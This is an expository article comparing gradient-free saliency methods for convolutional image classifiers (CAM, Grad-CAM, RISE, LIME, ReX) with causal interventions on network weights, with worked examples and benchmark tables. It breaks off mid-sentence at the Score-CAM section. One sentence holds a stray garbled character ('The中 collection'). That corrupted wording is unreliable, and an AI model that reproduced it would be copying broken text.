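# Gradient-free explanations of convolutional networks compared with causal interventions on their weights

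## Convolutional networks and explanations of their decisions

A convolutional neural network is a program that takes an image as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "husky" or "goldfish". Training on labelled photographs sets its weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output. Reading the weights one by one reveals almost nothing about why the network gave a photograph a particular label, so researchers have built methods that explain its decisions after training. Some hide parts of the image, or scale the network's internal activations by their effect on a score, and draw a heatmap over the photograph. Others remove pieces of the network and measure how its output changes.

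Gradient-free explanations and causal interventions on weights are more alike than their literatures suggest, because both involve changing something, running the network again and comparing the scores. They differ in how much computation they need and what their results mean, mostly because of what they change and what they change it to.

### One image, layer by layer

A convenient example is the network that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) adapted from GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. They tuned it on the 1.3 million training photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The network takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel.

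The early layers are convolutional. A filter is a small block of learned weights. A block three pixels high and three wide, for example, has 27 weights, nine for each of the three colours. The layer slides this block over the photograph. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products, so the sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge between dark and light. A function called ReLU then replaces every negative sum with zero. The resulting grid is the filter's feature map for that photograph. A layer has many filters, so its output is a stack of feature maps, with one channel per filter. The next layer's filters slide over the whole stack, so later filters come to respond to combinations of edges, then textures, then object parts.

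A pooling step between some of the layers shrinks the maps. Max pooling, the usual kind, keeps only the largest value in each small block of cells. The last convolutional layer in Zhou and colleagues' network has 1,024 filters, each of which produces a feature map of 14 by 14 cells. Each cell depends on a wide patch of the image, but its position in the map still corresponds to a position in the image.

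Global average pooling then collapses each feature map to a single number, its average. The class score is a weighted sum of these 1,024 numbers, with a separate set of weights for each class. Last comes the softmax, which turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(S_{c'})}$$

Here $S_c$ is the activation score of class $c$ before softmax, and $P_c$ is its probability. Explanation methods use one or the other, and the choice can change the explanation. For example, a network with only three classes might give activation scores of 4 for "husky", 3 for "wolf" and 0 for "cat", which makes the probability of "husky" 0.72. If hiding a patch of the image leaves the husky score at 4 but raises the wolf score to 5, the probability of "husky" falls to 0.27. A method that uses probability would therefore treat the patch as strong evidence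 for "husky", while one that uses activation scores would treat it as evidence against "wolf" with no bearing on "husky".

### CAM and Grad-CAM

A saliency map is a heatmap over the image that shows the estimated importance of each region to a class score. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes local explanations, which concern a single decision, from global explanations, which cover the model's behaviour on any input. A saliency map is local because it concerns one decision on one image.

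Class activation mapping, or CAM, is the method for which Zhou and colleagues built their network. Write $a_k(r)$ for the value of feature map $k$ at cell $r$ and $w_{ck}$ for the weight that connects that map to class $c$. They write the pooling as a plain sum over cells, which differs from the average only by a constant factor. The order of the two sums in the class score can then be swapped:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_{ck} \sum_r a_k(r) = \sum_r \underbrace{\sum_k w_{ck}\, a_k(r)}_{M_c(r)}$$

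The inner part, $M_c(r)$, is the class activation map. Its 196 cells add up exactly to the activation score, so in this network the map shows each cell's contribution to the score without any estimation. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph gives the heatmap. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

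CAM works only on networks whose pooled feature maps feed directly into the class scores, and many networks have further layers in between. Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers from existing classifiers and retrain them, which raised GoogLeNet's error on ImageNet from 31.9 to 35.0 percent. CAM then explains the modified network rather than the original.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this restriction by means of the gradient. The gradient of a score with respect to some quantity inside the network is the rate at which the score changes when that quantity changes by a tiny amount; software computes it by working backwards from the output. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the activation score $S_c$ with respect to every cell of feature map $k$, averages over the $Z$ cells, and uses the average, $\alpha_{ck}$, as the map's weight in the heatmap $H_c$:

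$$\alpha_{ck} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_r \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_k(r)}, \qquad H_c(r) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_{ck}\, a_k(r)\Big)$$

The ReLU discards cells with a negative total, on the reasoning that these probably belong to other classes. In the kind of network CAM needs, with pooling written as a sum, the gradient equals $w_{ck}$ at every cell, so its average does too, and Grad-CAM gives the same weights as CAM. Grad-CAM also works without retraining on networks with more layers after the convolutions, and it needs only one forward run and part of a backward run per image. It became the standard baseline for later methods because it applies to many networks and takes little compute.

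Outside CAM's special case, though, the averaging is a simplification. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, give an invented example. Three feature maps, each with 80 cells, detect different parts of an object in 15, 4 and 2 cells respectively, and the gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The part that covers two cells nearly vanishes from the heatmap, although each of its cells affects the score as much as each cell in the larger parts. Their Grad-CAM++ method reweights the gradients cell by cell to correct this. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, raise the more basic objection that a single coefficient covers the whole feature map, while later layers may use one corner of the map and ignore the rest.

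### When the gradient vanishes

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in the input, which can differ greatly from the effect of a large change, such as removing an object from a photograph. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a network of one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then saturates, meaning that it stays at 1 as $x$ increases further. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore zero, and a method that relies on the gradient at that point assigns $x$ no importance, even though $x$ alone accounts for the output's rise.

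The softmax has the same effect in a milder form. Suppose two classes have activation scores of 10 and 3. The first has a probability of 0.999, and the gradient of that probability with respect to its own score is about 0.0009. If one region of the image supplies 6 of the 10 points, extrapolating from the gradient suggests that removing it would lower the probability by about half a percentage point. In fact, the score drops to 4 and the probability to 0.73, a loss of 27 percentage points. Selvaraju and colleagues avoid this problem by differentiating the score before softmax, but their method is still affected by flat stretches that arise from ReLUs deeper in the network. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, list these flat stretches among their reasons for dropping gradients. Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, also present their gradient-free method as a response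 to criticism of gradient-based heatmaps.

Doing without gradients does not settle the matter, however. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a network with two inputs whose output is

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$$

If $i_1$ detects a husky's ears and $i_2$ detects its muzzle, and both equal 1, the output is 1 and both gradients are zero. Switching off either detector alone leaves the output at 1, and it falls to 0 only when both are off. A method that removes one part at a time therefore misses both parts, as the gradient does, and for much the same reason. To find them, it has to try combinations of parts, and $n$ parts have $2^n$ combinations.

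Shrikumar et al. and Sundararajan et al. respond by comparing the input with a reference, such as an all-black image, and dividing the whole difference in output among the input's features. Sundararajan et al. justify the reference by noting that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause. Causal theory has a precise notation for this comparison.

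### Observing and intervening

A structural causal model is a list of variables, each with an equation that computes it from its direct causes (its parents). Variables without parents take their values from a probability distribution. Intervening on a variable $X$ means replacing its equation with a fixed value $x$ and leaving all the other equations alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation $do(X = x)$ for this operation. In the model's graph, an intervention removes every arrow that points into $X$. *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) compares this to a randomised experiment.

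Intervening on a variable can give a different probability from observing it. Suppose that 30 percent of the photographs in a collection come from winter expeditions, that each of these shows both snow and a husky, and that no other photograph shows either. Every photograph with snow then has a husky, so $P(\text{husky} \mid \text{snow}) = 1$. If we instead paint snow into a randomly chosen photograph, the probability that it shows a husky is still 0.3, because adding snow does not change whether a husky is present. We write this as $P(\text{husky} \mid do(\text{snow})) = 0.3$. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives the general version, in which a common cause with probability $p$ determines both variables, so the probability is 1 under observation and $p$ under intervention.

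The中 collection alone also can't determine which answer is right. If snow produced huskies, the same 30 percent of photographs would show both, and $P(\text{husky} \mid do(\text{snow}))$ would be 1. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) makes the general point that two causal models can generate the same distribution of data, so predicting the effect of an intervention requires knowledge that the distribution doesn't contain. In epidemiology or economics, most of the difficulty is that this knowledge is missing.

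*Neural Network Attributions* (2019) treats a trained network as a structural causal model in which the neurons are the variables and the layers' arithmetic gives the equations. These equations are complete and exact, and a standard classifier has no hidden causes at prediction time. Anyone with a copy of the network can set one part to a chosen value, run the rest and measure the effect. If painting snow behind a beagle raises the "husky" score, then snow causes the score, even though it does not affect the dog's breed. The phrase "spurious correlation" is used both for the relation between snow and the score and for the relation between snow and the breed.

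The distinction between observing and intervening still matters inside the network. Suppose two filters both respond to thick fur, so their feature maps rise and fall together across photographs. The first connects to the "husky" score with a weight of 2 and the second with a weight of 0. The activity of both filters tracks the score equally well, but setting the second filter's feature map to zero leaves the score unchanged. A list of filters that are active when the network answers "husky" would include both, even though the second does not contribute to that answer.

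The usual summary of such an experiment is the average causal effect of a part $X_i$ on the output $\hat{Y}$, relative to a baseline value $x_i^*$:

$$\mathrm{ACE} = E[\hat{Y} \mid do(X_i = x_i)] - E[\hat{Y} \mid do(X_i = x_i^*)]$$

*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) splits this total into direct and indirect effects, because inputs may also influence one another in the world. For example, real snow reflects light onto a dog's coat. If someone greys out the snow pixels but leaves the coat unchanged, the change in score is only the snow's direct effect. Image-masking methods generally measure direct effects. The masked image, a brightly lit dog on a grey background, may be unlike anything in the training data.

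### Where to intervene

One can intervene at four places in a convolutional network. They differ in how far the effects of a change extend and how much access to the network it requires.

| What changes | Intervention | Applies to | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | set a region of the image to grey, black or a blur | one image | inputs and outputs |
| Feature map | $do(a_k = 0)$ at every cell | one image | activations |
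| Filter | set all its weights and its bias to 0 | every image | weights |
| Single weight | $do(w = 0)$ | every image, along one connection | weights |

A method that needs only the first row is a black-box method and works on any classifier, convolutional or not. In a plain convolutional layer, zeroing a filter makes its feature map zero, so for a single photograph the second and third rows are effectively the same experiment. But people typically zero a feature map to explain one decision, and remove a filter to learn what it contributes across a class or a whole dataset. Cutting a single weight leaves the filter working and blocks its signal to only one destination, so researchers can study the route by which a filter affects the score.

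Many parts of a network are candidates for explaining a decision. In Zhou and colleagues' network, the photograph has 50,176 pixels, the last convolutional layer has 1,024 feature maps, and just over a million connections link those maps to the class scores. Someone who knows the mechanism exactly can easily answer any one question about it, but still has to decide which questions to ask.

Activations can also be set to values other than zero. A survey by Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, lists three common replacements for an activation: zero, its average over a dataset, and its value on a different input. They demonstrate the last on a transformer, a different type of network, that classifies sounds from their spectrograms. While it processed a recording of rain, they replaced one early module's activation with the one from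 a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The activation score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed. This swap tested what information the module carries, whereas zeroing the module would have tested whether the network depends on it.

Cirillo and colleagues distinguish methods that attribute an output to input features from methods that intervene on internal components. They place Grad-CAM in the first group. The distinction is useful, but some methods fit both groups. Ablation-CAM, for example, intervenes inside the network by removing feature maps, and it produces a heatmap over the image.

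### Scores for comparing explanations

Heatmaps of the same decision often differ, and researchers commonly use a few scores to rank them. Most of these scores are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network's output depends on.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the deletion and insertion metrics. Deletion sets pixels to zero in batches, from most to least important according to the saliency map, and records the probability of the class after each batch until no pixels remain. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. Lower is better, because a good map ranks the decisive pixels first. If the probability runs 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0 as successive thirds of the image are removed, the area is about 0.32. A worse map that yields 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0 scores about 0.62.

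Insertion reverses the deletion procedure. It starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image, restores the pixels in order of importance, and measures the area under the rising curve, where higher is better. Petsiuk and colleagues start from a blur because pixels pasted onto a blank canvas create new shapes. For example, a network can classify an oval patch on plain grey as a balloon.

Average drop and average increase come from Chattopadhyay and colleagues. Multiply each image by its saliency map, so that only the highlighted regions stay bright, and run the network on the result. With $p_i$ as the network's confidence in the class on the full image $i$, $q_i$ as its confidence on the masked one, and $N$ images:

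$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\Big(0,\,1 - \frac{q_i}{p_i}\Big), \qquad \text{average increase} = \frac{100}{N}\times\big(\text{number of images with } q_i > p_i\big)$$

Average drop measures the relative fall in confidence, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is a drop of 50 percent. Average increase is the percentage of images on which confidence rises when the rest of the picture is faded, which can happen when the background was a distraction. A low drop and a high increase are good. Figures from different papers are not directly comparable because the masking step varies. Wang and colleagues, for example, limit the map so that half the pixels go dark. A good figure also does not prove that a map is good. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021), a decoy named Fake-CAM beat every real method on average drop.

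*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game, which tests a saliency map against human annotations instead of running the network again. The test uses the highest point of the map for a class known to be in the image. The point is a hit if it falls on an annotated object of that class, or within 15 pixels of one, and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is the proportion of hits for each class, averaged over the classes. Always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.5 percent on PASCAL VOC07, where large central objects are common, and 27.7 percent on MS COCO, where scenes are more crowded.

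Unlike the other four scores, the pointing game rewards agreement with people. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises cars by the road beneath them. The pointing game would score a map that wrongly highlights the car above one that correctly highlights the road.

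## Masking the image: RISE and ReX

Covering parts of a photograph and running the classifier again is a direct way to find out which parts the classifier depends on. The black-box methods that do this differ in which parts they cover together and in how they turn the resulting scores into an explanation.

### Occlusion and LIME

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes an early version of masking, which slides a grey square across the photograph and records the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. If the ball was still in view, the network's top prediction was "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering, but the class probability was most sensitive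 to covering a wheel. The strongest activation therefore did not identify the part of the car that most affected the classification.

The sliding square covers only one region at a time. If a husky's ears and muzzle are each enough for the label, covering one leaves the label unchanged, so the method misses both. The same problem occurs in the two-detector network of Shrikumar and colleagues. The square's fixed size may also not suit the object.

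LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, hides several regions at once. A standard segmentation algorithm first divides the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. LIME then makes many copies of the photograph, greys out a random selection of superpixels in each, and records the class probability $f(z)$ for each copy $z$. A list $z'$ of ones and zeros marks the superpixels that are still visible in that copy. Finally, LIME fits a linear model to these results by choosing the weights $w$ that minimise

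$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - w\cdot z'\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Here $D(z)$ is the distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. To keep the explanation short, LIME gives only a few superpixels a nonzero weight (ten in the paper's image examples). The explanation highlights the superpixels with positive weights.

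LIME does detect the ears and the muzzle. Suppose it uses four copies that count equally and show both parts, only the ears, only the muzzle, and neither. The network gives 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the best fit assigns each part a weight of 2/3. But the fitted model predicts 4/3 for the full photograph, because a sum of weights cannot represent that either part is enough on its own. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear model when the network is highly non-linear even near the image, and they suggest reporting how well the model fits the sampled copies. They also note that superpixels cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", since the tone is not in any particular patch.

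### How RISE scores a pixel

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, also hides many regions at once, but it needs no segmentation and fits no model. It defines the importance of a pixel as the average class probability over random masks that leave the pixel visible. Let $I$ be the photograph and $M$ a random mask with a 1 for each visible pixel and a 0 for each hidden one. Multiplying them pixel by pixel, written $I\odot M$, gives the masked photograph. The heatmap value at pixel $\lambda$ is

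$$H(\lambda) = E\big[f(I\odot M)\mid M(\lambda)=1\big]$$

To turn this into something a computer can estimate, start from the average over all masks, but multiply each score by $M(\lambda)$. This keeps the scores of masks that show the pixel and replaces the others with zero. Dividing by the probability that a mask shows the pixel then gives the average over those masks alone. Because $M(\lambda)$ is always 0 or 1, that probability equals its average, $E[M(\lambda)]$, so

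$$H(\lambda)=\frac{E\big[M(\lambda)\,f(I\odot M)\big]}{E[M(\lambda)]}$$

There are far too many masks to try them all, so RISE draws $N$ of them at random and uses the sample average:

$$H(\lambda)\approx\frac{1}{N\,E[M(\lambda)]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

In RISE, the heatmap is a weighted sum of the masks. Each mask's weight is the probability that the network assigns to the target class when given the masked image.

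A small example uses four masks, each showing two quadrants of a photograph of a husky. The quadrants are labelled A, B, C and D, and the face is in A.

| Visible quadrants | Probability of "husky" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 |
| A and C | 0.7 |
| B and D | 0.1 |
| C and D | 0.2 |

Each quadrant is visible in half of the masks, so $N\,E[M(\lambda)] = 4 \times 0.5 = 2$. Quadrant A scores (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75, B and C each score 0.45, and D scores 0.15.

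The map correctly ranks A first, but it ranks B and C well above D only because B and C each happened to share a sampled mask with A, while D did not. If the two missing pairs, A with D and B with C, give probabilities of 0.75 and 0.15, then averaging over all six masks leaves A at 0.75 and gives B, C and D 0.35 each. RISE never subtracts the average score with the region hidden, so even an irrelevant region has a positive value. Only the differences within a map are informative, and the 0.35 is not the amount that B, C or D contributes to the score.

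In practice Petsiuk and colleagues avoid masking each pixel independently. Changing scattered pixels can cause large swings in a network's output, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has $2^{50{,}176}$ possible masks. They build each mask in three steps:

1. Fill a 7 by 7 grid with ones and zeros, each with probability 1/2.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between grid points with weighted averages of the nearest values. Each cell becomes 32 pixels wide, with soft edges.
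3. Crop a window of 224 by 224 pixels at a random position, which shifts the mask by up to 32 pixels in each direction.

The grid has only $2^{49}$ patterns, and the random shift keeps the cell borders from always falling in the same places. The soft edges also avoid sharp outlines that the network might respond to. However, interpolated masks dim some pixels rather than hiding them, so the derivation above, which treats each pixel as either visible or hidden, holds only approximately for RISE's masks. Neighbouring pixels also mostly appear and disappear together, which limits how fine a detail the heatmap can show.

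Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, classify 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, which output they measure and how they summarise the results. Occlusion, LIME and RISE all replace pixels with fixed values and measure the network's prediction. They differ mainly in how they summarise the results. Occlusion reports the effect of removing one region, LIME reports the weights of an additive model, and RISE reports the mean prediction when a region is included.

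### RISE's results in 2018

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with Grad-CAM, LIME and a sliding square 64 pixels wide. They used the ImageNet validation photographs and two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | 0.0980 | 0.6663 |
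| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | 0.1014 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.1087 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding square | 0.1421 | 0.6618 | 0.1158 | 0.5917 |

RISE scored best in every column, even though Grad-CAM has access to the network's activations and gradients. The comparison with LIME is less clear, because RISE used 8,000 masks per image on ResNet50 and 4,000 on VGG16, while LIME used 1,000 samples. The deletion test also resembles RISE's procedure, because both set pixels to zero and record the class probability.

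The pointing game checks whether the highest point of the map falls on the object. On VGG16, RISE did best, scoring 87.3 percent on PASCAL VOC07 against 80.0 for the next best method, a variant of Zhang and colleagues' excitation backprop. On MS COCO the gap was much smaller, 50.7 to 49.6. On ResNet50, CAM scored higher than RISE on both datasets, with 90.6 to 88.9 on VOC07 and 58.4 to 55.6 on MS COCO. RISE was the only black-box method in this comparison.

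The maps can also help diagnose mistakes. ResNet50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep.

The RISE paper also shows failures, in which the map highlights the important features but leaves bright patches scattered over the background. It attributes these partly to sampling error, which also put B and C above D in the four-mask example, and says that this occurs especially when objects vary in size. The error of a random average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the noise takes four times as many masks. RISE's average scores on ImageNet barely changed between three runs (the standard deviation for ResNet50 insertion was 0.0006), but an average over thousands of photographs can be stable even when individual maps are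 not. For weather-forecasting networks, *GeoXplain* (2026) found that the correlation between individual maps from independent draws of masks rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. That check covered only nine cases and used forecasts rather than photographs, but it suggests that even a thousand masks can leave visible noise.

### Actual causes and responsibility

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes ReX, a tool that also works by masking but chooses its masks differently and returns a set of pixels instead of an average. ReX is based on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event.

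The obvious test for a cause, whether the outcome would have been different without it, fails when causes are redundant. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) gives the example of two arsonists who each drop a match in a forest so dry that one match is enough to burn it down. If either had kept his match, the forest would still have burned, so the test implies that neither match caused the fire.

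Halpern and Pearl's theory deals with such cases by allowing other changes first, which it calls a contingency. Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, give a simplified version for images. A pixel is an actual cause of the label if there is a set of other pixels, the contingency, that satisfies two conditions:

- Hiding any or all of the contingency leaves the label unchanged.
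- Hiding the whole contingency and the pixel together changes the label.

The pixel's responsibility is $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the size of its smallest contingency. A pixel that is not a cause has responsibility 0.

The same definitions apply to regions. If the husky's ears and muzzle are each enough to produce the label, hiding the muzzle leaves the label unchanged, but hiding the ears as well changes it. The ears are therefore an actual cause with the muzzle as contingency, and their responsibility is 1/2. If the network needs both parts, hiding the ears alone changes the label, so $k=0$ and the responsibility is 1. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) gives an example in which one input of a classifier changes the output only after two others have changed, so its responsibility is 1/3.

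To apply the theory, Chockler and colleagues treat the classifier as a causal model of depth two. The first layer has one variable per pixel, equal to 1 if the pixel keeps its original value and 0 if a mask replaces it. The second layer has a single variable, equal to 1 if the masked photograph gets the same label as the full one. The theory behind ReX is therefore causal, but it doesn't describe what the filters do, because the entire network is inside the equation for the second-layer variable.

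In this model, an explanation is a set of pixels that produces the original label when everything else is masked, and no smaller part of the set does the same. A photograph can have several explanations. Chockler and colleagues also define a new measure. A pixel's sufficient responsibility is 1 divided by the number of pixels in the smallest explanation that contains it. For the husky, counting regions instead of pixels, this reverses the earlier values. If either part is enough, the ears alone are an explanation and have a sufficient responsibility of 1. If the network needs both parts, the ears have 1/2. Unlike the 2021 measure, which is highest for necessary parts, the 2026 measure is highest for parts that are sufficient on their own.

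The formal link to actual causation is also less direct than the name "causal explanation" suggests. Chockler and colleagues prove that a set of pixels is an explanation exactly when masking those pixels is an actual cause of the blank image not getting the label. This result is about which pixels would restore the label on a blank image, so it does not show that the same pixels are necessary in the full photograph.

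The model assumes that pixels are causally independent, so changing one does not change any other. Chockler and colleagues defend this as accurate for images because a person who steps in front of a bus hides part of it but does not alter the pixels that remain visible. The assumption can be poor for other data. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, studied a network that used data from a US food-assistance programme, where some inputs determine others. Ignoring these links more than doubled the median number of reported causes, 14.9 percent of which were spurious under their causal model. For photographs, the assumption is reasonable as long as the question is how the network responds to pixels, rather than how the scene produced them.

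### How ReX finds an explanation

Finding an exact explanation is impractical for a photograph. To show that a set is not minimal, it is enough to exhibit one smaller subset that also produces the label, but to confirm that it is minimal one must rule out all of them. Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set is an explanation is co-NP-complete. This places it among the hardest problems of the kind in which a single counterexample settles a "no". No one knows an algorithm that solves such problems in polynomial time, so ReX uses an approximation:

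1. Split the photograph at random into four rectangles. Run the network on every combination of visible rectangles, with the rest masked, and note which combinations keep the label. There are 14 combinations to test besides the full image and the blank one.
2. Give each rectangle a responsibility of $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other rectangles that must be hidden before hiding this one changes the label.
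3. Split the responsible rectangles into four again and repeat. If the label needs two rectangles together, keep one visible while refining the other, then swap them. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than ten pixels or when all four have equal responsibility.
4. Divide each rectangle's responsibility evenly among its pixels. Repeat the whole procedure from 20 random starting splits and combine the results into a map.
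5. Starting from a fully masked image, restore pixels in order of responsibility until the original label returns. The restored pixels are the explanation.

Repeated splits matter because a single split can be uninformative. If the object sits in the centre of the photograph, for example, all four rectangles may be equally responsible. For a photograph of a bus with a person in front of it, the map was crude after one pass but had a clear peak around the rear tyre after 100 passes.

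The number of runs of the network is at most proportional to $2^s nN$, where $s=4$ is the number of rectangles per split, $n$ the number of pixels and $N$ the number of starting splits. It therefore grows at most linearly with image size, whereas checking every subset of pixels would take $2^n$ runs. To achieve this, the method assumes that the most responsible pixels lie inside the most responsible rectangles, and by default it refines only the smallest combination that keeps the label. Step 2 also uses the formula from 2021 to approximate sufficient responsibility, although the two can disagree, as with the husky's ears. The last step guarantees that the final set produces the label, but some of its pixels may be unnecessary.

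### The size of ReX's explanations

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with black-box tools and with tools that use gradients or activations. Most of these tools produce only a map, so the researchers applied step 5 to every map and measured how much of the image was needed to recover the label. The table gives the average percentage on ImageNet photographs for ResNet50, for ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) and for ViT, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

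| Tool | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3 | 2.9 | 16.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9 | 3.4 | 62.8 |
| LIME | 6.5 | 4.9 | 22.5 |
| RISE | 10.3 | 6.2 | 33.6 |

The paper's summary figure of 3 to 5 percent of the image fits the two convolutional networks on all four datasets, but on ViT, ReX's explanations covered 14 to 22 percent. ReX had the smallest explanations throughout, though its lead over Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt was small. This test favours ReX because its explanations are defined to be as small as possible.

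On insertion, ReX ranked first on all four datasets with ResNet50. LIME did better than ReX on all four with ViT and on one with ConvNeXt. RISE did worse than in 2018. On ImageNet with ResNet50, it scored 0.89, behind Grad-CAM's 1.01 and ReX's 1.11. Scores can exceed 1 because Chockler and colleagues divide them by the network's confidence in the full photograph. One possible reason for the reversal is that they insert pixels into a constant background, while Petsiuk and colleagues start from a blurred photograph.

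Another test used photographs with patches pasted where they did not change the label. Any part of an explanation that falls on a patch is probably a false attribution. With ResNet50, an average of 97 percent of the ReX explanation lay outside the patches, compared with 89 percent for LIME, 88 for RISE and 85 for Grad-CAM. KernelSHAP reached 92 percent with explanations that covered two thirds of the image, so a score around 90 is not impressive. ReX's 97 percent is better evidence because its explanations averaged only 3 percent of the image and could easily have landed on a patch.

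These results show that a black-box tool can match or beat Grad-CAM on common measures, but not that a smaller explanation is better. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, ran ReX on 15 networks and found that the average explanation ranged from 5 percent of the image for one version of ConvNeXt to 25 percent for Inception-ResNet. In all 15, explanations were larger when the network had misclassified the photograph. Nearly every masked image in the procedure is off-distribution, and they suggest that the size of an explanation indicates how well the network copes with such images. A small explanation may therefore reflect the network's tolerance for masking as much as the photograph.

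### An average and a sufficient set

RISE and ReX run similar experiments, but their outputs mean different things. Suppose a photograph has three regions: the husky's ears, its muzzle and the background. Each is visible in half of the masks, independently of the others. If either the ears or the muzzle is enough for a score of 1, RISE gives the ears and the muzzle 1 each and the background 0.75. If the network needs both, the values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. Rescaling each set of values to the range 0 to 1 for display makes the two heatmaps identical. ReX would distinguish these cases, because its explanation would contain one region in the first and two in the second.

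In the first case, however, ReX's explanation might show only the ears, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the muzzle has no effect. RISE would highlight both. ReX's map can still include regions that a single explanation leaves out. Chockler and colleagues extracted four separate explanations from the map for one photograph of a starfish.

A ReX explanation is easier to check than a RISE map, because a single run of the network shows whether the selected pixels produce the label. But that run tests the pixels only against a masked background, and a set that is sufficient there can stop being sufficient when more of the original image is visible. In an example from Kelly and Chockler's *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), a small set of pixels was enough for ResNet50 to answer "ladybug". Restoring at most 20 more pixels from the same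 photograph changed the answer to "eft", a young newt, although the answer for the full photograph was again "ladybug".

The network can also assign the label with very little confidence, since the label only has to score higher than each of the other classes. For a photograph of a washbasin, the network's confidence was 0.6 on the full image and 0.04 on the sufficient set. Kelly and Chockler therefore propose "complete" explanations, which produce the label when shown alone and change it when hidden. A complete explanation can also be required to reach a minimum confidence. For the washbasin, the network's confidence on such a set was 0.757, and hiding the set changed the label to "toilet seat". Across three networks and three datasets, ReX needed about 4 percent of the image on average to reproduce the label, but about 53 percent to reproduce the network's original confidence as well.

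## Weighting feature maps: Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM use the network's internal activations, unlike RISE and ReX, which get their masks from random grids and rectangles. Like Grad-CAM, they add up the feature maps of one convolutional layer, usually the last, with a weight $\alpha_{ck}$ for each map, and apply a ReLU. They differ from Grad-CAM only in how they set the weights. Grad-CAM uses an average gradient, whereas Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM change something, run the network again and use the measured effect.

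### Score-CAM, step by step

Wang and colleagues motivate Score-CAM with a case in which Grad-CAM's weights look wrong. They took three feature maps with Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021 and used each as a mask, so that only the region where the map was active stayed visible. The map with the highest weight, which covered the animal's head, raised the class score the least. They therefore propose to weight each map by the score that its region achieves:

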